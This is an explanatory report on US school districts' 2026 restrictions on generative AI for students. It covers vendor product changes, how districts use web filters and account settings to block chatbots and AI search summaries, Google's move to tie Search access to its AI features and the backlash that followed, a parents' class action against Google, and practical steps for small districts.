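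The main professional associations had set out their views before the bans. Richard Culatta, who heads ISTE+ASCD, an association of educators that also owns EdSurge, told the industry in June not to expect the backlash to disappear. In *Tech Backlash Prompts Responses From Leader of Top Ed-Tech Group* (Klein, 2026), he said some people were wrong to think it was "just some crunchy parents who have too much time on their hands".

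CoSN, which represents school districts' technology staff, opposed bans more openly. Its chief executive, Keith Krueger, wrote that "no school ban will stop the risks already emerging" from AI (Krueger, in *From Risk to Readiness*). He was responding to a Brookings Institution report on the risks of AI in education and wanted districts to get more help using AI well. CoSN's members have a practical reason to oppose bans, because they would have to enforce them by finding every AI feature in hundreds of products.

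Neither CoSN nor the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), which represents software companies, appears to have made a prominent statement about the September restrictions. That would fit the industry's earlier response to state laws. *US states set new limits on AI use in classrooms* (Miller, 2026) reported in late August that new laws could complicate the market for AI companies but had drawn little formal opposition from them. Companies may have lobbied in private, or may not have wanted to argue publicly with parents.

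### Product changes and AI for teachers

Magma Math and All In Learning removed the AI that New York objected to. Magma Math also introduced paper versions of its math problems, and its chief executive, Henrik Appert, emphasized the company's interest in contact between students and teachers, according to 商傳媒. Paper problems would also help in districts that limit screen time, whatever their policy on AI.

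It isn't clear whether either company built a setting that other districts can use. If they did, New York has made it easier for the next district to restrict AI, because an administrator could keep the math program and turn off the hints. A setting for each grade would be especially useful to a district like Fairfax County, whose ban covers only elementary school. Google already lets administrators turn off Gemini, but its separate dispute with districts over AI in search shows that companies won't always agree to remove a feature.

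Companies can also sell AI to teachers, who are still allowed to use it in both cities and in many districts that restrict students. Stanford SCALE's *Schools Ban AI For Students While Teachers Get It Free* is about this contrast. Companies were already offering AI tools to teachers before September. OpenAI had started its ChatGPT for Teachers pilot by the previous autumn, and Education Week noted in August that Anthropic had recently launched Claude for Teachers, joining other companies that already had such tools. The restrictions may give companies another reason to concentrate on teachers, but there is no good evidence yet that any company changed its plans because of New York or Los Angeles.

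Students can still receive AI-written material through products sold to teachers. For example, a teacher can ask a chatbot for a worksheet, check it and hand it out on paper. EdReports notes that some products also combine teacher and student features, which makes it harder to tell when a teacher will review what the AI produces. A district that wants only the teacher features would need the company to separate them from the student features.

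### Sales and contracts

Nobody appears to have published how much revenue or investment companies lost because of the two cities' restrictions. Amira had the clearest commercial loss, since its program was in more than 200 New York schools before the city barred it. The company also faced a phase-out in Baltimore County and lost reading tests in some New Mexico districts, but privacy and screen time were major issues there, so its losses shouldn't all be attributed to New York.

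New York had begun to slow sales before the moratorium, when the chancellor asked schools in July to pause software purchases. Chalkbeat called this the city's most concrete step so far to limit schools' access to AI and other classroom technology. New York City Public Schools also prohibits schools and staff from accepting gifts from vendors, including free versions of paid software. That could hurt a small company that relies on teachers trying its product before a school pays for it.

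Districts had other reasons to be careful. Education Week reported that Los Angeles paid $3 million for a chatbot from AllHere, a company that later filed for bankruptcy and whose founder faced fraud charges. School boards that remember AllHere may question contracts more closely, even if they have no interest in a moratorium.

Rules that vary by district could also favor large companies. One district may want a product without generative AI, another may want one without voice recordings, and a third may want less screen time. HMH can probably afford to make several versions of a program more easily than a company with ten employees can.

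### From objections to promises

By November, the trade magazine Tech & Learning had published *Everyone Hates AI. Where Did Schools Go Wrong?* (Ofgang, 2026), which argued that mistakes in how schools adopted AI had eroded much of the goodwill towards it.

On 2 December, EdSurge reported that Microsoft had made safety and privacy commitments for its AI in schools. Keierleber's *Microsoft Pledges to Bake Safety Into AI for Schools* describes the pledge in the context of nationwide efforts to ban AI and reports that some observers wanted the company to go further. Microsoft had a direct stake in New York, where it had helped build the chatbot that the city turned off, but the timing doesn't prove that the moratorium prompted the commitments.

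The pledge may reassure a district worried about student data, but it would do less for a board that thinks children should learn to write without AI, because students could still have a safe chatbot write their essays.

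## Can a district switch generative AI off?

A school district can quickly block a chatbot's website, but removing generative AI from the search engine, word processor and design software that students use every day is much harder. Victor Lee, a Stanford education professor who has studied AI's effect on schooling, thinks switching it off completely may be impossible. Klein (2026) reported his view in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*, a week after New York City and Los Angeles announced their restrictions. Lee suspected that districts that say they are banning generative AI are only turning off chatbots and tools that would write a student's essay or solve a math problem.

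A district has a reasonable chance of doing that on its own equipment.

### What a district controls

Most public school districts already have the main tool, a web filter, because the federal Children's Internet Protection Act of 2000 requires schools that take certain internet subsidies to use one. The filter's maker sorts websites into categories such as gambling, games and AI, and updates the lists. An administrator chooses which categories to block for which students, then adds exceptions by hand.

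A district can run the filter on the school's network, on each laptop, or on both. Administrators can also change settings on student accounts and in some software the district has bought.

| Control | What an administrator can change | Where it works |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Which websites open over the school's internet connection | At school, on any device that uses the school Wi-Fi |
| District laptops and tablets | Which websites, apps and browser extensions students can open | Wherever the student takes the device |
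| Student accounts | Which Google or Microsoft services each group of students can use | On any device where the student signs in to the school account |
| Purchased software | AI features inside a product, if the company provides a switch | Wherever students use that product |

District staff can group student accounts by grade and switch a service off for one group. For example, they could turn off Google's Gemini chatbot through 8th grade and leave it on in high school. A Google guide to AI in education distinguishes these school accounts from personal Google accounts, which the school doesn't manage.

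### One homework assignment

Suppose a 7th grader has to write a page explaining what mitochondria do, in a district that blocks generative AI for all students.

When a student types a chatbot's address into the browser on her school Chromebook, the filter matches it to its AI category and displays a notice that the category isn't allowed. Los Angeles does this with a product called Lightspeed, according to the SmarterArticles blog post *Three Years to Adopt, One Summer to Undo* (2026). She gets the same notice on her own laptop while signed in to her district profile, which matches Dale's account of the Los Angeles block. If she signs out of that profile at home, the filter no longer applies.

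Category lists also have gaps. A chatbot that launched last week may not be on the list yet, and a homework site with a built-in chatbot may be listed under education instead of AI.

When a student searches Google for "mitochondria", she finds an AI summary at the top of the page with a diagram and a list of functions, citing Wikipedia and Encyclopedia Britannica (Altavena, 2026, *A big fight over a little box of text*). That may be most of what her teacher asked for. The district can't block Google to remove the summary without ending ordinary searches too.

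AI Mode, Google's chatbot-style search, is easier to block than the AI summary in ordinary search results. AI Mode has its own web addresses, so a filter in the laptop's browser can block them and leave ordinary search alone. The summary appears on the same page as the links. A filter on the school network usually can't separate them, because websites encrypt their pages and the filter can read little more than the site's name. Software inside the browser can hide the summary because it works after the browser has decrypted the page, but somebody has to fix that software whenever Google changes the page.

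Even if a student scrolls past the AI summary in her search results, some of the links may lead to text that AI wrote, and Klein notes that websites don't always label it.

If the district has turned off Gemini for a student's account, its writing help in Google Docs should be gone. The Google setting doesn't affect the AI image and layout features in Canva and PowerPoint, though. The district needs an off switch from each company, as New York did for the 38 products on its list. Staff also have to decide what to switch off. Lee points out that the predictive text that finishes a sentence used to work without generative AI, but some programs now use it. The student may see the same suggestion either way.

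Finally, she takes out her phone. The network filter may still block the chatbot on the school Wi-Fi, but none of the district's controls apply if she uses a cellular connection and a personal account. She can then copy the answer into her notebook. A teacher can enforce a phone ban in class, but not at home.

Kelly Clancy, who leads the New York parents' group PACES, told Klein that saying districts should give up because AI is in everything is "a lazy argument". The homework example mostly supports her, because the district could make copying an answer less convenient during a lesson, even if it couldn't stop a determined student with a phone. Meg Leta Jones, a Georgetown professor who studies how technology affects families, also thought districts could turn off the most problematic features that students use. She preferred to leave such decisions to schools or communities, because families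 in a very large district often want different things.

Lee doubts that a district can remove every trace of generative AI. He expects "weird, unexpected edge cases" in which a teacher, student or parent asks whether a tool is allowed, so a district with a ban needs somebody to answer those questions.

### Google Search before November

Google's search engine was a large gap in any restriction. Google is the dominant supplier of American classroom technology, and its Chromebooks are in about 80% of classrooms, according to *Google faces lawsuit from parents over AI in schools* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News.

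In 2025, Google's *5 new ways we’re helping students and young people learn and grow* explained that administrators could manage access to Gemini through the same console they used for other school services, and that younger students' accounts would soon be included. But Jiang reported in *Schools Caught Flat-Footed After Google Makes Gemini Chatbot Available to All Students* (2026) that Gemini was on by default when Google opened it to all K-12 students in August 2026. A district that didn't want it therefore had to turn it off.

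Google had never let schools disable AI summaries, and turning off AI Mode took "challenging technical workarounds", according to *Google promises to stop doing students’ homework for them* (Meltzer, 2026), a Chalkbeat article.

Los Angeles disabled AI Mode on student devices at the start of the school year and told students not to interact with the AI summaries in search results. As Klein pointed out, that instruction was a weak solution because a student can't easily "unsee" an answer at the top of the page.

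The advocacy group Common Sense Media had rated both features an "unacceptable" risk for children, citing inaccurate answers and poor responses to signs of unsafe behavior. *Chicago parents protest Google's AI school policy* (Eng, 2026) cites a finding that the summaries are wrong about 10% of the time. That error rate is a particular problem for students looking up unfamiliar topics, such as a 7th grader who doesn't yet know what mitochondria do.

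### Google's ultimatum

On 3 November, Google announced new controls for schools. *Designing responsible AI for learning*, a blog post by Chris Phillips, Google's general manager of education, presented new learning features and a different approach to school settings (Phillips, 2026). The company said it had surveyed administrators and teachers and believed that "schools should have control over AI in their classrooms", according to CBS News' *Google to end search access for schools that block its AI tools*.

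Under the new settings, Gemini, Gemini Notebook, Gemini in Google Classroom, and Google Search would all stay off for students until an administrator enabled them, as Schwartz (2026) reported in *Google To Turn Off Google Search For K-12 Schools*. But a district that rejected the AI would also lose Search. Its students would see a message that Search was unavailable, according to McNeal (2026) in *Google is making it harder for schools to say no to AI*.

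In *How Will Google's New AI Search Policy Affect Schools?*, Ross (2026) expected the account changes in early 2027 and noted that students would keep Google Classroom, Docs, Sheets and Drive. Ross is an educator who has promoted classroom technology since 1994.

Chalkbeat's reports describe the condition slightly differently. Seminera wrote that districts couldn't use the search engine if they disabled AI Mode. Meltzer wrote more broadly that any district that wanted no AI on school devices would have to give up Search. Phillips told Meltzer that a school that wanted AI off had "the choice to not have search on at all".

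His technical explanation was that AI is too deeply integrated into Google Search for the company to just turn it off. This is hard to accept as a complete answer because, as Eng points out, anyone can remove the AI response from a single search by typing "-ai", so Google can evidently produce a results page without one. Search may rely on AI in other ways, such as ranking links, but the districts complained about the text that students read. Ross likewise argued that deep integration doesn't prove a version without generative AI is impossible.

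Google also has a commercial reason to keep the summaries. When Axios asked in 2025 why users couldn't turn them off permanently, a spokesperson said people found them so helpful that they searched Google more often.

Google's better argument came from Kevin McKee, a research scientist at its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. He told Meltzer that AI models normally do the work for the user, but students have to do the work themselves to learn. Google's answer is Guided Learning, which walks students through examples and questions. Gemini would work this way in Google Classroom, and Google would test Guided Learning in Search with some American schools from late November.

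Accounts differ on how much Guided Learning would change Search. Meltzer reports that it would replace the AI summaries on school accounts. Ross describes a choice between two versions of Search, one with summaries and open-ended chat and the other with Guided Learning in place of the chat. Both versions use generative AI, so New York's moratorium would apparently rule out either one for a 7th grader.

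Common Sense Media had not published a separate review of Guided Learning, but its reviewers thought the original version showed promise. They rated the school version of Gemini "high risk", partly because students could easily get it to do their assignments. Eisha Buch, who leads the group's work on teaching and learning, called the offer a "choice that isn't really a choice" and thought very few schools could avoid Google Search.

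### The backlash and a partial retreat

Schools Beyond Screens called the announcement "bullying" and asked regulators to intervene. Senator Bernie Sanders called it "extortion", Eng reports. Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, accused Google of using its search monopoly to coerce schools. New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, said no corporation should have the power to dictate how the city teaches its children.

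By 9 November, Google had partly backed down. According to Eng, it no longer required schools to accept the Gemini chatbot to keep Search, but it still wouldn't offer them a version of Search without the AI summaries at the top of the page. Google didn't answer when Axios asked why. The Associated Press report of 1 December still describes the original condition, so a district should get the current terms from Google in writing.

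On 11 November, protesters gathered in Chicago and in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for a national day of action against "Big tech bullies in our schools". In Chicago, students, parents and school board members stood outside Google's office. Seminera's headline quotes their message to the company as "we don't want your Gemini". Cassie Creswell of Illinois Families for Public Schools, which helped organize the Chicago protest, objected to a for-profit company setting the terms for how schools use technology.

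Seminera also reported that Chicago had "recently" blocked student access to generative AI, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. That suggests the block was a new decision that autumn rather than a continuation of the district's earlier policy. The district had not decided how to respond to Google, but was exploring ways to suppress the summaries itself. It said it would "look to other search solutions" if it couldn't.

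### The districts' own filters

Los Angeles was already further along, having disabled AI summaries in Google searches on school-issued devices in November, again without a formal announcement. Bridie Lee, a leader of Schools Beyond Screens in Los Angeles, said the change surprised parents and students, according to PBS News' *As Google threatens to cut schools' search access, Los Angeles blocks AI* (2026).

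At the school board's AI committee meeting that month, the district's chief information officer, Jack Kelanic, described Google's changes as "a deeper embedding of AI into the education suite". He added, to applause, that the district was not bound to Google's products if they no longer suited its priorities. Teachers and other staff kept access to AI Mode.

Los Angeles did not need a new setting from Google. A district can presumably leave Search on in its Google account settings and use its own filter to remove the summaries. That could work even after Google's new rules take effect, though a page redesign might break the filter. Hiding a summary doesn't necessarily stop Google from processing the child's search, so the filter addresses worries about learning better than worries about privacy.

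Chicago promised the same on 3 December. Ed Wagner, the district's chief information officer, told a board committee that his office would update its filters that night, test them for a week and then extend them to the whole district. He said staff had also begun talking to other search providers, but Kelleher reports that he gave no specifics.

Karen Zaccor, the board member who had asked Wagner for the update, was also working with parents' groups on a resolution about generative AI, screen time and privacy. She may have more support than the early election results suggested, since Eng counts at least 11 winners who signed the pledge for a three-year moratorium, enough for a majority.

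San Francisco had also blocked Google's chatbot and AI summaries on student Chromebooks by 5 December, according to The San Francisco Focal's *SFUSD Blocks Google AI Search Features on Student Chromebooks* (2026). More than 1,200 parents had signed a petition, and the district cited concerns about critical thinking and privacy. The article mentions a broader push to limit generative AI in classrooms. However, a block on Google's features alone is much narrower than the Los Angeles moratorium, because students could still open other chatbots.

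### The lawsuit against Google

On 1 December, parents from eight states sued Google, its parent company Alphabet, and DeepMind in federal court in Marshall, Texas. The Chicago Tribune covered the case the next day. The parents filed a class action and want to represent other American families whose children use Google's products at school.

Tech Justice Law's *Class Action Lawsuit Demands Google End Compulsory AI Features in Education Setting* (2026) sets out the main allegations. Tech Justice Law is one of four organizations representing the families. They allege that Google:

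- knowingly marketed and distributed defective products to schools;
- put so many routes to AI into its education software that it harmed children's minds, learning and privacy;
- used its monopoly position in education to coerce schools into using its AI.

These are the lawyers' claims, and no court has ruled on them. The families want a court order, not financial damages. The order would make Google disable the AI features in its education products, including Gemini. It would go much further than the filter in Los Angeles, because it could also take Gemini away from districts that want students to use it.

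Google responded that it designs its tools to support classroom learning, "not maximize screen time or engagement", and that it would review the claims. It also said it gives schools control over the technology in their classrooms. The claim about control is broadly true of Gemini but not of the AI summaries.

Democratic members of Congress, including Greg Casar, Becca Balint and Pramila Jayapal, raised a related complaint about competition. They asked the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to investigate, and argued that Google was using its dominance in search to get ahead of other companies that sell AI tutoring. But an investigation or a lawsuit could take years, and schools have to decide what to do about Google's new settings in early 2027.

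### What a small district could copy

A district with 2,000 students and two technicians could copy the Los Angeles block on chatbots fairly easily by blocking its filter's AI category for student accounts and turning off Gemini. The technicians should then sign in as a test student on a school laptop and a personal one, both at school and at home, to see which chatbots still open.

Before a district switches generative AI off, its special education staff and teachers of English learners should list the tools their students rely on. Klein notes that some translation and read-aloud programs use generative AI, so blocking all of it could cut off assistive technology that the district must legally provide.

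AI summaries in search results are harder for a district this size to switch off. It can't realistically write and maintain its own software to remove them, so it should ask its filter company whether the filter can. Altavena reported that by 7 December software companies were competing to offer districts a workaround. The district could also switch to another search engine, but Ross warns that staff would have to check its AI features, its privacy practices and whether it works with the school's other systems. Telling students to ignore the summaries costs nothing, but Los Angeles tried that first and replaced it within about three months.

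Doing nothing also carries a risk. Under the plan Google announced on 3 November, Search would be off for students until an administrator turned it on. Jiang (2026), in *Google's New Rules Hand Schools Hard Choices About AI and Search*, describes an "on/off" switch that schools will soon have to set. Unless Google has changed that default, students in a district whose technicians missed the announcement could lose Search even though no one chose to restrict AI.

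New York's review of purchased software would be the hardest part to copy. Companies can't easily ignore a customer like New York, yet the city still ended up with a disputed list. A small district could start with the five or six programs its students use most and ask each company whether students see AI-generated material and whether the district can turn it off. Clancy argues that restrictions push companies to remove problematic features, so a small district with no bargaining power might benefit from changes made for New York.

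Federal rules could add to the work. Meltzer reports that the Trump administration is considering whether to require schools to adopt limits or let parents opt out in order to receive internet subsidies. Opt-outs would be particularly awkward for a small technical staff, who might have to manage settings for individual students instead of one setting for each grade.

Whether a district can enforce its policy also depends on the wording. Two technicians could mostly enforce a rule against chatbots and AI writing tools on district devices and school accounts. If the school board promises parents that students won't encounter generative AI at school, it could break that promise the first time a student searches Google, because the results might include an AI-generated summary.
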